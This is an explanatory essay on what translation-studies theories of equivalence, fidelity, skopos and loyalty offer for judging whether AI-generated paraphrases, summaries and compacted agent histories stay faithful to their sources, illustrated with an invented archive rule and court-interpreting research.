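# Judging whether AI paraphrases and summaries are faithful: what translation studies offers

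## What does it mean to call a rewritten text faithful?

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is the relation a rewritten text must have to its original, the source text, if readers are to use it in place of the original. A rendering is any text made to stand in for a source text, such as a Spanish translation of an English contract, a patient leaflet drawn from a clinical guideline, or a one-page summary of a court judgment. Translators have argued for more than two thousand years about how a rendering should relate to its source text, and translation studies, the academic field that took up the argument in the twentieth century, still has several rival answers. The argument now matters even to people who never deal with a foreign language. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, paraphrase, summarize and condense documents and instructions on request, and someone has to judge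 whether the result can replace the original.

### Rewording as translation

Translation usually means putting a text into another language. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson defined it more broadly and distinguished three kinds. Intralingual translation, or rewording, replaces words with other words of the same language. Interlingual translation is the usual kind, between languages. Intersemiotic translation turns words into nonverbal signs, as when a director adapts a novel into a film. Jakobson argued that the meaning of a word is its translation into another sign, usually a fuller one, so a speaker who explains "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is already translating. Some translation scholars reject this broader definition and keep the term for work between languages. The broader definition is useful for judging AI rewriting because paraphrase,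 summary and simplification are all rewording, and much of what translators have learned about loss applies to them.

Synonyms seldom match completely in meaning. Jakobson's example is "every celibate is a bachelor, but not every bachelor is a celibate", where a celibate is someone bound not to marry. Replacing one word with the other changes the claim. Whole messages can match more closely than single words, because a writer can add words to make up the difference in meaning.

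Grammar also makes translating between languages difficult. Someone translating "I hired a worker" into Russian has to find out whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed, because Russian grammar requires both details and the English sentence gives neither. Someone paraphrasing English in English has much less of this difficulty, so grammar rarely justifies adding or omitting a detail.

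The oldest quarrel in the field is between word-for-word and sense-for-sense translation. In *De optimo genere oratorum* (46 BC), Cicero explained that he had not translated two Greek speeches, by Aeschines and Demosthenes, word by word into Latin because he thought he owed his readers the weight of the words and not their number. More than four centuries later, Jerome defended himself in *To Pammachius on the Best Method of Translating* (395) and gave this preference its lasting formula, "sense for sense and not word for word".

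Eusebius of Cremona, a monk who knew no Greek, had asked Jerome for a Latin version of a Greek letter from one bishop to another. Jerome dictated a quick translation for Eusebius's private use, and about eighteen months later someone took it from Eusebius's desk and passed it to Jerome's enemies. They accused him of falsifying the letter by writing "dear friend" for "honourable sir" and leaving out the words "most reverend pope". Jerome called these trifles and said the sense was intact. His accusers thought that a translator who drops a bishop's title has changed something that matters. Both sides could claim to be defending the sense of the letter, and Jerome's sense-for-sense formula does not settle which of them was right. Later theorists of equivalence, meaning sameness of value in some stated respect, have tried to specify which parts of the sense must survive. Jerome himself exempted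 scripture from the formula, because he held that even the order of its words was a mystery.

One of Jerome's examples applies directly to instructions. In Mark's gospel, Jesus says "Talitha cumi" to a girl, and the evangelist explains the phrase as "Damsel, I say unto thee, arise". The original means only "Damsel, arise", so the evangelist added "I say unto thee". Jerome defended the addition because it gives the impression of someone calling and commanding. He was protecting the sentence's directive force, which is whether its author is using it to command, forbid, permit or recommend.

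### How language models rewrite texts, and who checks the result

A language model uses the same process to paraphrase a text, summarize it or rewrite an instruction. Given a source text and a request for a shorter, plainer or differently worded version, it generates a new text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It generates every word anew rather than cutting phrases from the source and keeping the rest, so no step guarantees that small words such as "not" and "unless" will reappear.

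The next reader of the rendering is often another run of the model. An agent is a program that works through a long task by calling a language model repeatedly and carrying out the actions it specifies. The model's context window limits how many tokens it can accept at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes context compaction, in which an agent nearing that limit replaces its working history with a summary or a selection and continues from that. The agent may well keep the full history in storage, but the later steps do not use it because of the cost. In an example Tirmazi and colleagues work out, summarizing a history of 800,000 tokens afresh for a single query costs $13, and generating the summary takes about 26 minutes.

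Each compaction also works from the output of the previous one. Jakobson had warned that repeatedly translating an isolated sentence between English and Russian could strip it of all its content, and he cited a colleague who compared this to a series of bad currency exchanges. Those losses came from differences between the two grammars, whereas compaction loses content because of the limit on length. Standing instructions are especially vulnerable to that limit. In real working sessions, compaction dropped users' instructions on how to work and what to avoid six times as often as their descriptions of what to build, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026).

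Human readers seldom go back to the source text either. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. When Google placed an AI-generated summary above its search results, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Observational data cannot show that the summaries caused the difference, but a randomized experiment had a similar result. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, from the Indian School of Business, describes how a browser extension hid the summaries from some of more than 1,000 US participants. Where summaries appeared, clicks to outside websites fell by about 39.8%.

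People who get news from chatbots report more checking than this. In the survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 9% of all respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, a little under half of those users, said they always or often click through to the original story. These users are unusually engaged, though, and the figure relies on their memory, whereas the browsing studies recorded what people did.

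Readers may also misjudge how much a summary has influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026) compared AI summaries of product reviews with the reviews themselves in an experiment with 278 participants. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, yet the summaries sometimes influenced their judgments more, and had more influence when people read them first. Links to sources do little to protect readers who don't follow them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a large experiment in which references raised people's trust in AI search results even when the references were wrong or invented.

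Readers who don't check a summary against its source are not being careless. A summary is useful because it saves them from reading the original, and they would lose that benefit if they checked every one. Eusebius was in the same position with his Latin letter. Someone other than the person who relies on a rendering will usually have to test whether it is faithful.

### The archive rule

An invented example illustrates the possible failures. A company posts a two-sentence rule for the contractors who work in its archive, and three people or programs rewrite it.

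| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Source text | Contractors may enter the archive between 9:00 and 17:00. They must not copy any file unless the records officer has approved the copy in writing. |
| Rendering A | Contractors can use the archive during office hours and should get approval before copying files. |
| Rendering B | Contractors may enter the archive from 9:00 to 17:00. |
| Rendering C | Entry to the archive by contractors is permitted 9:00–17:00; copying of files by them without prior written approval of the records officer is prohibited. |

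Most people would prefer to read Rendering A, but it would get a contractor into trouble. It replaces "must not" with "should", omits the records officer and no longer requires written approval, and "office hours" may or may not mean nine to five. Rendering B contains nothing false, but it omits the ban on copying. Rendering C is stiff because it uses nouns where verbs would do, but it keeps both halves of the rule at full strength.

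Suppose a contractor telephones the records officer, hears "yes, go ahead", and copies a file. She has broken the rule under both the source text and C, because she has nothing in writing. A contractor who had only A would think she had followed the rule, and one who had only B would not know she had to ask.

Support means that every claim in the rendering follows from the source text. Most papers on automatic summarization use "faithfulness" for this property alone, so the word is much narrower there than in translation studies. B has full support but lacks completeness. A rendering is complete if it keeps everything in the source text that its brief requires. The brief states who the rendering is for, what it is for and what it must keep. B fails badly if the brief is to tell contractors how to behave in the archive, though it would be enough for a door sign that gives only the opening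 hours.

Fluency is how natural and easy to read a rendering is, regardless of its accuracy. A is more fluent than C, and a reader who sees only the renderings has little else to judge them by.

Support is usually defined in terms of entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Entailment can hold in only one direction, as with Jakobson's celibates and bachelors. The source text entails B, but B does not entail the source text, because readers can't infer the ban from B. The source text and C entail each other, or nearly do.

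Rules fit this definition a little awkwardly, because a command is neither true nor false. The usual solution is to compare what each text allows and forbids, as in the case of the telephone call. Even then, A is hard to judge. A contractor who must get approval before copying presumably also should get it, so a strict logician could argue that the source text supports the second half of A. But readers take "should" as a sign that the writer stopped short of "must", and wrongly conclude that approval is only advisable. Directive force needs a separate check because a test that looks only at what follows logically from the source can miss this error.

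### True to the source and true of the world

A rendering can be faithful to its source and still be false. Suppose the records officer's monthly report gives the number of approved copies as 40 when the real number was 14. A faithful summary will repeat the 40. A summary that gives 14 will be true, but it will mislead a reader who takes it as an account of what the officer wrote. Jakobson described translation as a kind of reported speech, in which the translator passes on a message from someone else. Similarly, a journalist who accurately quotes a minister's false statement has not made a reporting error. Judging whether the statement is true requires other evidence.

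In the opposite case, a statement in a summary is true but the source does not support it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) found an example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, which studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article was about the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London and did not give the year of the election. A model's summary and a journalist's summary both included "2016", which was correct but could not have come from the article. Maynez and colleagues use the term hallucination for any part of a summary that the source does not support, including true additions like this one. They told their raters to mark only hallucinations and to ignore the general quality of the summary.

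They also reported that researchers disagreed about whether to tolerate such additions, and they themselves favored tolerating those that are true and improve the summary. Their own results gave this view little support at the time, since more than 90% of what the models added from outside the articles was wrong. Those models were primitive by present standards, but the ones with the most general training already had the highest share of true additions. Additions like "2016" will probably become more common as models acquire more factual information.

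Adding accurate information that the source lacks may improve a news summary, but it is harder to defend in a summary of a rule. If a model condenses the archive rule and adds "except on public holidays", the addition may describe the building correctly, but nobody with authority over the archive put it in the rule. An auditor who checks whether the source supports each claim will flag the addition, while one who checks only whether each claim is true will let it through if it is accurate.

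Checking by hand is slow, so researchers now use software for much of it. One older method, FactCC, labels each sentence of a summary as entailed by the source text or not. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) objects that such a label has no degrees, so a sentence with a slight change of wording can get the same label as a complete fabrication. A newer method is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or label another text. The prompt can cover any of the properties above, but someone has to include them. A judge asked only whether rendering B contains an error can correctly answer no and leave the missing ban unreported.

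## Is there one meaning that every faithful rendering must keep?

Anyone who asks whether a rendering keeps the meaning of its source, including someone writing a prompt for an LLM judge, assumes that two texts can mean the same thing. Structural linguistics, which treats each language as its own system, gave translators reason to doubt this. French "mouton" covers both the living animal and its meat, while English "sheep" covers only the animal, so the two words have different values in their languages. On this view, translation ought to be impossible, because few pairs of words have the same value. Mossop, in *Review of Anthony Pym, Exploring Translation Theories*, retells the answer that translation theorists developed from the 1950s on, which is that translators work with a word as it is used at one point in a text, rather than with its dictionary entry. At that point "mouton" means either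 the animal or the meat, and "sheep" or "mutton" may have exactly the value they need.

Theorists of equivalence have disagreed ever since about which kind of value must stay the same, such as what the words refer to or how they affect a reader, and some decided that the concept was useless. Rabadán Álvarez (2022) replies in *Equivalence* that every account of translation needs some tie between a rendering and its source text, however that tie is defined, because otherwise nothing would distinguish a translation from any other piece of writing.

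### Nida's kiss and handshake

Eugene Nida was an American linguist who organized Bible translation from the 1940s on and trained the translators, who often worked in languages very different from Greek and Hebrew. He started from the premise that no two languages match, so a translation can only come close to the original. In *Principles of Correspondence* (1964), he distinguished two ways of coming close.

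In formal equivalence, the translator stays as close as possible to the form and content of the original message. Nouns are translated as nouns, sentences are kept whole, and each key term is always translated with the same word, so that someone reading Plato in English can follow how he uses the term. Footnotes explain anything this leaves obscure. The test of dynamic equivalence is equivalent effect, meaning that readers should relate to the message in substantially the same way as the original audience did. If the readers have never seen snow but describe very white things as "white as egret feathers", the translator uses that phrase for "white as snow".

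Nida's best-known example comes from Paul's letter to the Romans, where Paul tells them to greet one another with a holy kiss. A formal rendering keeps the kiss and adds a note that this was a customary greeting at the time. J. B. Phillips, whose English New Testament Nida singled out for seeking equivalent effect, wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around".

The handshake became notorious. Munday's *Introducing Translation Studies* (2016) notes that such substitutions are common, and cites an Arabic translation of Harry Potter in which a kiss on the cheek becomes a wave and a goodbye. The translation theorist Lawrence Venuti used the handshake in a lecture to argue that the whole principle of equivalent effect was invalid. A blogger who heard the lecture replied, in Translationista's *Farewell, Dynamic Equivalencer* (2011), that the example is bad but one bad example does not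 refute a principle.

That reply is fair, but the example raises a difficulty because Paul's sentence is an instruction. Phillips also writes a command, but he changes the act from a kiss to a handshake. A reader who shakes hands has done what Paul asked if Paul wanted warmth among the members of a congregation, but not if he was prescribing a rite. Phillips had to decide what the instruction was for, and his readers have no way of noticing that he made this decision.

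Nida thought the right approach depended on the kind of message, the translator's purpose and the audience, so he did not recommend this treatment for every text. He called literal renderings perfectly valid for some messages and some readers. He described a stricter standard for renderings meant to make people act, whose wording must be so clear that nobody can misunderstand it. He also warned against trying so hard to be unambiguous that a plain message sounds like a legal document. Rendering C of the archive rule has that fault ("copying of files by them without prior written approval ..."), but it is forgivable by Nida's ranking, which puts meaning before style when the two conflict.

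### Equivalent in which respect?

The German scholar Werner Koller replaced Nida's pair with five ways a rendering can match its source text, which Rabadán Álvarez sets out. Denotative equivalence concerns the things and facts outside the text that the words refer to. Connotative equivalence concerns the associations the words carry. Text-normative equivalence concerns the conventions of a type of text, so that a contract reads like a contract. Pragmatic equivalence concerns the people who receive the text and its effect on them, and formal equivalence concerns the text's form and aesthetic qualities. Two of the renderings of the archive rule get very different results when judged by these five criteria.

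| Respect | Rendering A ("should get approval") | Rendering C ("is prohibited") |
|---|---|---|
| Denotation | Partly lost: no records officer, no writing, vague hours | Kept |
| Connotation | Friendlier than the source text | Colder and more bureaucratic |
| Text norms | Reads like advice | Reads like a rule |
| Effect on readers | A contractor may copy a file after a spoken "yes" | The same conduct as under the source text, if readers get through the sentence |
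| Form | Two sentences become one | Two sentences become one, with nouns for verbs |

A translator often cannot satisfy all five at once. Munday reports an example from Qian Hu, who argued against equivalent response in a series of papers in 1992 and 1993. The closest Chinese words for "animal", "vegetable", "mineral" and "monster" are dòng wù, zhí wù, kuàng wù and guài wù, and all four contain the character wù, "object". A translator who gets each denotation right adds a repetition that the English words do not have. Anyone who demands only "the same meaning" leaves the translator to decide which of the five to compromise.

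Koller's list has no separate entry for directive force, and instructions need one. Hale's *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research* discusses a case, recorded by Mason and Stewart, in which a daughter interpreted for her father. He told her in Italian to call the other party an idiot. She said, "My father won't accept your offer." She understood that he was refusing and passed that on, but she left out the force of his refusal, and he reprimanded her for it. Rendering A weakens the ban on copying in much the same way.

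A translator can also add force. Mossop describes an example connected with the theorist Ernst-August Gutt, in which the source text reads "The back door is open" and its readers know that there are thieves around. For readers who don't know this, a translator might write "We should close the back door". The writer may well have meant this, but the translation turns a statement into a recommendation. Someone checking a rewritten instruction would do well to treat directive force as a sixth respect and check whether the rewrite has strengthened or weakened it.

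### Equivalents that translators find and equivalents they make

Pym's *Natural and directional equivalence in theories of translation* separates theories in which the translator looks for an existing equivalent from theories in which the translator creates one. He calls the existing kind natural equivalence. Mossop illustrates it with the road sign "slow". A translator working into French asks what word makes drivers slow down in France and finds the verb "ralentir", where a dictionary would suggest the adjective "lent". The match works in both directions, so a translator who starts from the French sign will arrive at "slow".

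When equivalence is directional, translating the result back may not recover the original wording. A translator may decide that German readers will get more from "englische Eliteschule" (English elite school) than from "Eton", but hardly anyone translating the German phrase into English would choose "Eton". Another translator could keep the name, and both could defend their choice, so the source text does not determine the result.

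Pym suspects that even natural equivalents have a history. Committees fix many technical terms, and "Friday" matches Spanish "viernes" because the seven-day week spread from the Middle East. Mossop finds this exaggerated and asks what historical process could lie behind "water" and "agua". For judging a rendering, the origin of a match matters less than whether a reader could recover the source's meaning from it. Replacing "between 9:00 and 17:00" with "from 9:00 to 17:00" loses nothing, but replacing it with "office hours" leaves the reader unable to recover the times.

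Summarizing is largely one-way, because many different source texts could shrink to the same few lines, so a one-way step is not in itself an error. Converting the rendering back will often reveal such a step, but not whether the loss matters. "Englische Eliteschule" does no harm in a novel where the reader only needs to know that a character had a privileged upbringing, but it would be useless on a job application. An auditor can check a natural equivalent against usage, by looking up the wording of French road signs, but a directional one has to be justified by what its readers need to know.

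### Quine's rabbit

The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised a more radical doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests this by asking "gavagai?" on other occasions and seeing when people agree. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at the animal means pointing at all of these.

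The linguist might ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. To do so she needs the local expression for "is the same as", and she can translate it to suit her guess. If she thinks "gavagai" means a rabbit part, she takes the expression to mean "belongs to the same animal as", and the answers still fit her guess. Quine argued that by making such adjustments throughout the language, two linguists could write complete translation manuals that contradict each other but both fit everything the speakers say or would be disposed to say. He held that once the speakers' dispositions are all accounted for, there is nothing further for a manual to be correct about, so the linguists are not missing evidence that would identify the correct one. He called this the indeterminacy of translation, and he thought it also applied between speakers of the same language.

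If Quine is right, two sentences never share a meaning beyond the ways people use them. We then could not judge whether a rendering is faithful by whether it keeps such a meaning, because there would be none to keep.

Noam Chomsky replied to Quine in the late 1960s that evidence never completely settles a theory in any science, and that linguistics is no worse off than physics. Quine responded that when the evidence fits more than one theory in physics, there is still a fact about which is right, but that translation has no such fact. This is their main disagreement, and the rabbit example alone cannot settle it. Gareth Evans, in *Identity and Predication* (1975), looked at how speakers combine words. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, people should agree to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot. If they refuse, "rabbit" explains their speech better. A supporter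 of Quine can keep the "rabbit part" translation by giving "white" an odd meaning too, though the account becomes steadily more contrived. John Searle objected in 1987 that he knows he means rabbits and not rabbit stages, so an argument that implies otherwise must have a false premise. He thought the false premise was that observable behavior is all there is to meaning.

We can find that "must not" has become "should" without settling this dispute. Quine's rival manuals all fit the same behavior, so nothing can decide between them. Readers of the source text and readers of Rendering A, however, would give different answers about the contractor who has only a spoken "yes". Quine accepted such differences in what people assent to as evidence. He thought a linguist could identify a word for "not" by observing that adding it to a sentence turns agreement into disagreement.

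Mossop observes that when a source text is unclear, working translators do research, ask an expert or the author, or, failing that, guess or write a note to the client. They know that some uncertainty will remain but don't consider it an obstacle, because communication within a single language is imperfect too.

### Can anyone measure an equivalent effect?

Juliane House, a German linguist, rejects Nida's test of whether two groups of readers respond alike on practical grounds. The test looks attractive if use and reaction are what people can observe, but House (2001) argues in *Translation Quality Assessment* that an equivalent response is useless as the criterion of a good translation if nobody can measure it. By her account, researchers had tried reading aloud, rating procedures and other ingenious tests, and none had captured anything as complex as the quality of a translation. Most of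 these tests also ignored the source text, so researchers could not use them to tell how the translation related to it.

Others have asked whose response counts. Peter Newmark, a British theorist whom Munday quotes, called the success of equivalent effect "illusory". A modern English reader of Homer cannot react as a listener in ancient Greece did. Nida himself conceded that translators are not always sure how the original audience responded.

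A courtroom removes some of these difficulties, because the witness speaks and the jury listens within the same few minutes. When a witness testifies in Spanish before an American court, jurors who know no Spanish depend on the interpreter's English. Berk-Seligson's *The Bilingual Courtroom* draws on seven months of observation and 114 hours of recordings from federal, state and municipal courts. The interpreters tended to add polite forms of address, hesitations and hedges (words that soften a statement). In one exchange that Hale quotes, a defendant said "Es una casa chica" (it's a small house), and the interpreter said, "Well, it's a small house," which states the same fact but makes the defendant sound less sure of it.

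Susan Berk-Seligson then tested whether such changes matter by giving mock jurors one of two English renderings of the same Spanish testimony, one that kept the witness's polite forms and one that omitted them. According to Hale's account, the mock jurors as a whole rated the witness as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy when the English kept the polite forms. In a parallel experiment with hedges, those who heard the hedged English judged the witness significantly more harshly than those who heard the same testimony without hedges. Berk-Seligson (2002) concluded in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* that an interpreter who alters a witness's politeness also alters the jurors' impression of the witness.

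Register, the level of formality, also had an effect. The Open University's *Remaining impartial* summarizes a 1996 law article by Gibbons and Grabau, which drew on mock-juror research into Spanish testimony and its English interpretation. Mock jurors rated witnesses more favorably when the interpreter used more formal English than the witnesses had used in Spanish. They generally rated witnesses as less intelligent and trustworthy when the interpreter put their statements into the passive voice.

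The results for jurors who knew Spanish are harder to interpret. Hedges in the English did not significantly affect their ratings, and polite forms raised only their ratings for competence and intelligence. Hale points out that these jurors could hear the original testimony. They may have ignored the English, or noticed the missing courtesies and marked down the interpreter. Berk-Seligson therefore could not be certain whether they were responding to the original or the English.

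These experiments compare one rendering with another, but Nida's test requires comparing the rendering's audience with the source text's audience. Hale made that comparison in a 2004 study. Spanish speakers rated four witnesses from their original testimony. English speakers rated the same witnesses from the court interpreter's actual words, from a polished rendering without hesitations and hedges, or from one that copied the witness's style as closely as possible. The polished English received better ratings than any other version, including the Spanish original. The style-copying English received almost the same ratings as the original. Three of the four interpreters had improved their witness's standing, and the fourth had damaged it.

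Hale's result comes closest here to a successful test of equivalent effect. But in *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*, a review of the book in which Hale reported the study, Angermeyer (2005) complains that Hale reports no tests of statistical significance for her quantitative claims. Without such a test, "almost identical" ratings from two different groups of people are weak evidence of equivalent effect.

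House was therefore too pessimistic if "effect" means how a particular group rates a particular quality, such as credibility, but she was right about effect as a whole. Other experiments show that much of it has nothing to do with wording. In *Mock jurors' perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter*, 302 English speakers and 464 Spanish speakers listened to interviews with a 7-year-old and a 14-year-old, half of them through an interpreter. Their impressions of the children differed even though the interpretation was verbatim. In *Interpreting accent in the courtroom*, participants rated a witness more favorably when the interpreter had a foreign accent. Better wording would not have removed these differences. Impressions also need not decide the verdict. In *Well…ah…* (Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues, 2000), the rate of guilty verdicts among Hispanic mock jurors did not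 depend on whether the prosecution witness testified in English or through an interpreter.

Angermeyer also doubts that interpreters should aim for an equal effect. Listeners tend to judge hesitant speakers less credible or less intelligent, which is often a prejudice. An interpreter who imitates the hesitations so that the jury will distrust the witness as much as listeners to the original would helps pass on that prejudice. Hale, by contrast, holds that accuracy means letting the jury perceive the witness as a Spanish-speaking listener would. They disagree about what an interpreter owes the witness and the court, so better measurements would not settle the question.

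Some changes can be counted by comparing the source text with the rendering, without testing jurors. Hale reports that Berk-Seligson examined one interpreter's Spanish renderings of 504 leading questions, which push a witness toward an answer, and found that half were wrong. For example, the interpreter turned "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" into a plain "Did you make a report about this incident?" In Hale's own collection of 1,957 questions from Australian courts, interpreters dropped tags such as "did you not" about 52% of the time. One reason she gives is that they did not realize how much the tags mattered. The juror experiments help to show which kinds of loss matter. When the reader is a language model, researchers can give it the source text and the rendering in turn and compare what it does.

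### Why scholars dropped equivalence, and why Pym and House kept it

Equivalence went out of fashion only partly because it was hard to measure. *European Translation Studies, une science qui dérange* (Pym, 1995) traces the decline to the 1980s. Gideon Toury held that every text a culture accepts as a translation is equivalent to its source text in some way, and that scholars should describe how. Hans Vermeer treated a translation's purpose as decisive and equivalence as just one possible goal among many. Mary Snell-Hornby claimed to have found fifty-eight types of equivalence in German writing on the subject. She dismissed the term as vague and said it presented "an illusion of symmetry between languages".

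Toury's approach suits a historian of translation but doesn't help an auditor, because Rendering A would become equivalent as soon as the company pinned it up. Vermeer's point about briefs is sound, since what a rendering must keep depends partly on its use. Pym objects to Snell-Hornby's argument on the grounds that none of the linguists in Koller's survey assumed languages were symmetrical, and that Nida's dynamic equivalence assumes they are not. Snell-Hornby's fifty-eight types of equivalence are a problem for people who use the word "equivalence" without saying which type they mean.

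Pym defends equivalence as a belief. Readers of a translation presume that it corresponds to its source text, and clients pay translators so that they can presume it. The belief may be an illusion, but translation could not work as a social practice without it. As Mossop explains Pym's view, a professional translator only has to avoid writing anything that would make readers doubt. This account describes well how people come to trust a rendering, but because it only describes that, it can't be used to judge whether the trust is justified. For example, nothing in the wording of Rendering A would make a contractor suspicious.

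House requires more than belief, because she regards equivalence as what makes a text a translation and as the fundamental criterion of its quality. She informally interviewed thirty German speakers at the University of Hamburg, including support staff and students of medicine and economics, and found that they thought of a translation as a reproduction of comparable value. The sample is small and comes from one university, but the finding fits the way most people use the word. The equivalence she defends is relative to the situation in which a text is used, and no algorithm can determine it in advance.

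None of these scholars, on either side, defends sameness of meaning as such, and the objections to it do not apply to a match in a specific, named respect. An auditor can turn each such respect into a question and check whether both texts give the same answer. Here the questions are who has to approve a copy, in what form, and whether copying without approval is forbidden or only discouraged. The source text and Rendering C give the same three answers. Rendering A leaves the first two questions open and changes the answer to the third, and Rendering B answers none of them.

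## Does the purpose of a text decide what counts as faithful?

Rendering B of the archive rule fails as an instruction to contractors but would work well in a leaflet of opening hours. In the late 1970s the German translation scholar Hans Vermeer built a general theory on this kind of difference and named it skopos theory, after the Greek word for purpose. He and Katharina Reiß published the fullest account in German in 1984, which appeared in English as *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action* (2014).

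### Putting the purpose before the source text

The highest rule of skopos theory is that the purpose of a translation determines how the translator should make it. Reiß and Vermeer write this as Trl = f(Sk), where Trl is the translation and Sk its purpose. The f means only that the translation depends on its purpose, so the formula can't be used to calculate a translation. The purpose depends in turn on the intended readers, and a translator who knows nothing about them cannot tell whether a given purpose makes sense. Clients and publishers also influence the purpose, usually through the brief.

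Reiß and Vermeer treat the source text as an "offer of information" from which each reader takes what he or she can use. The translator is one of these readers, and the translation is a second offer, made to other people, about the first. Reiß and Vermeer require some tie to the source text, which they call fidelity, but they rank it last. A translation must first serve its purpose, then make sense to its readers, and only then agree with the source text as the translator understood it.

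A printed German obituary can rightly be translated into English in two different ways, depending on the purpose. If the reader wants to know what German obituaries are like, the translator keeps the elaborate wording. If the aim is to tell people in Britain that someone has died, the translator writes the kind of notice they are used to. Neither text would serve the other purpose well. A purpose can even make it wrong to keep parts of the source. Reiß and Vermeer mention a translation of *The Arabian Nights* for children, which critics could fault for keeping passages that those critics considered harmful to minors.

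Reiß and Vermeer call a rendering adequate if the translator's choices consistently fit its purpose. They call it equivalent only if it can do the same job for its readers as the source text did for its own. Equivalence is therefore a special case of adequacy, and some clients don't want it. In *Translating as a Purposeful Activity* (2005), Christiane Nord gives the example of a Brazilian school report that a student needs for a scholarship application in Germany. The translator shows the university how the Brazilian school assessed the student, with an annex explaining the marks, rather than turning the report into a German school-leaving certificate.

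Schäffner points out in *Skopos theory* that closeness to the source text is itself a legitimate purpose, so none of this is a recommendation to translate freely. A client who needs a contract translated, for example, will probably ask for a close translation.

### House's objections

House objects that skopos theorists never say explicitly what they mean by "function" or how to test for it. They seem to mean something like a text's effect in the real world, but they do not show how to identify that effect or how a translator's wording produces it.

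Reiß and Vermeer do offer a weak test of success. They count an action such as a translation as successful as long as nobody protests against it. They also observe that readers do not normally compare a rendering with its source text, so Rendering A would pass until it got a contractor into trouble. A more specific brief than "inform contractors about the archive" would be easier to test. For example, it could require that a contractor who reads only this text knows that a spoken yes is not enough, which can be checked by asking a few people who have read only the text.

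House also objects that an offer can be declined, which leaves the translator free to accept or reject anything in the source text. A translation is bound both to its source text and to the situation of its new readers, and House thinks skopos theory deals properly only with the second.

One of Reiß and Vermeer's own examples supports this complaint. The Spanish novelist Pedro Antonio de Alarcón retold a bawdy folktale in a way that would not offend young ladies, and said so in his foreword. His German translator put the vulgarity back. A character who shouts in the novel that he needs no advice says crudely in the translation that he would like to relieve himself on it. Reiß and Vermeer conclude that the translation is not equivalent to the novel but is adequate to the translator's goal. They require purposes to be justifiable, but here they do not ask why the translator was entitled to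 choose a goal that the author had expressly ruled out.

### Nord's reply: loyalty to people

Nord accepts part of this criticism. She agrees that if the purpose justifies the method, clients could have a source text manipulated however they liked. Anthony Pym had put this more harshly in 1996, writing that functionalism produces "mercenary experts" who will fight for any purpose if paid. In *Function plus Loyalty* (2007), Nord responds that a purpose is acceptable only if it is compatible with the translator's responsibility to the author, the client and the readers.

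Nord distinguishes fidelity, which is a relation between two texts, from loyalty, which is a translator's responsibility to the author and the readers. Her example is the Greek word "porneia" in the New Testament, which can mean prostitution, adultery, incest and several other things. English Bibles traditionally have Paul tell the Corinthians to flee "fornication", and most German ones use "Unzucht". According to Nord, English readers take this to mean sex outside marriage and find Paul old-fashioned. She says German readers think of practices that the law punishes, agree with Paul that these are dreadful, and conclude that he is not talking to them. A translator who uses the same word throughout is faithful to the surface of the text. Nord nevertheless considers this disloyal both to Paul, whose appeal doesn't have its intended effect, and to readers, who trust the translation to convey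 it accurately.

Loyalty also includes a duty of disclosure. Readers in different cultures expect different things of a translation. In *Scopos, Loyalty, and Translational Conventions*, Nord argues that a translator who departs from these expectations must tell readers how and why, so as not to deceive them. J. B. Phillips's "hearty handshake" would have been much less objectionable with a footnote saying that the original text has a kiss.

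Nord had to defend this position after publishing a German New Testament with the theologian Klaus Berger in 1999. It used modern expressions such as "sex scandal", and one reviewer called the modernization completely idiotic. Nord replied that the preface had explained the purpose, so critics could judge only whether the translation achieved it. But telling readers about a purpose does not make it a good one, and by Nord's own standard a translator may not turn an author's intention into its opposite, however openly. Some readers will also skip the preface. The translators used a better device when they added the word "new" to a phrase about God's creation. They put the word in square brackets, so readers see the addition where it occurs.

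Loyalty does not settle every conflict, because the author, client and readers may expect incompatible things. Nord says translators need only take these expectations into account and explain any departure from them. Loyalty also depends on knowing what the author intended. That is difficult with Paul, but a company that has issued a rule about its archive can be asked what it meant.

### Overt translations, covert translations and versions

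House keeps equivalence as the standard but varies what has to be equivalent. In an overt translation, readers know that they are "eavesdropping", as House puts it, on a text meant for other people. An English edition of ancient Greek poetry that keeps the references to Greek myths is an example. A covert translation works like an original text written for its new readers, as translated advertising usually does.

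House compares source text and translation at several levels. Function is how a text is used in its situation. Genre is the class of texts that share its purpose, such as contracts or sermons. Register covers the subject matter, the relationship between writer and reader (including formality), and whether the text is written or spoken. The table shows where House thinks a translator must aim for strict equivalence.

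| Level | Overt translation | Covert translation |
|---|---|---|
| Function: the text does for its new readers what the original did for its own | No | Yes |
| Function at second remove: new readers can see what the original did for its own | Yes | Does not apply |
| Genre | Yes | Yes |
| Register | Yes | No |
| Wording | Yes | No |

In a covert translation, the translator may change register and wording to suit the new readers' conventions, which House calls applying a cultural filter. House wants evidence for each change, preferably from research comparing the two cultures. Without it, the translator should assume that the two cultures' conventions are compatible.

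House designed this scheme for translation between languages, but the covert column also suits a paraphrase that has to replace its source text. Rendering C changes the register and wording of the archive rule, as a covert translation may, but C still works as a rule. Rendering A turns the rule into advice, which changes its genre and function, the two levels at which a covert translation has to match its source. House remarks that covert translation is more deceptive than overt translation, as A illustrates.

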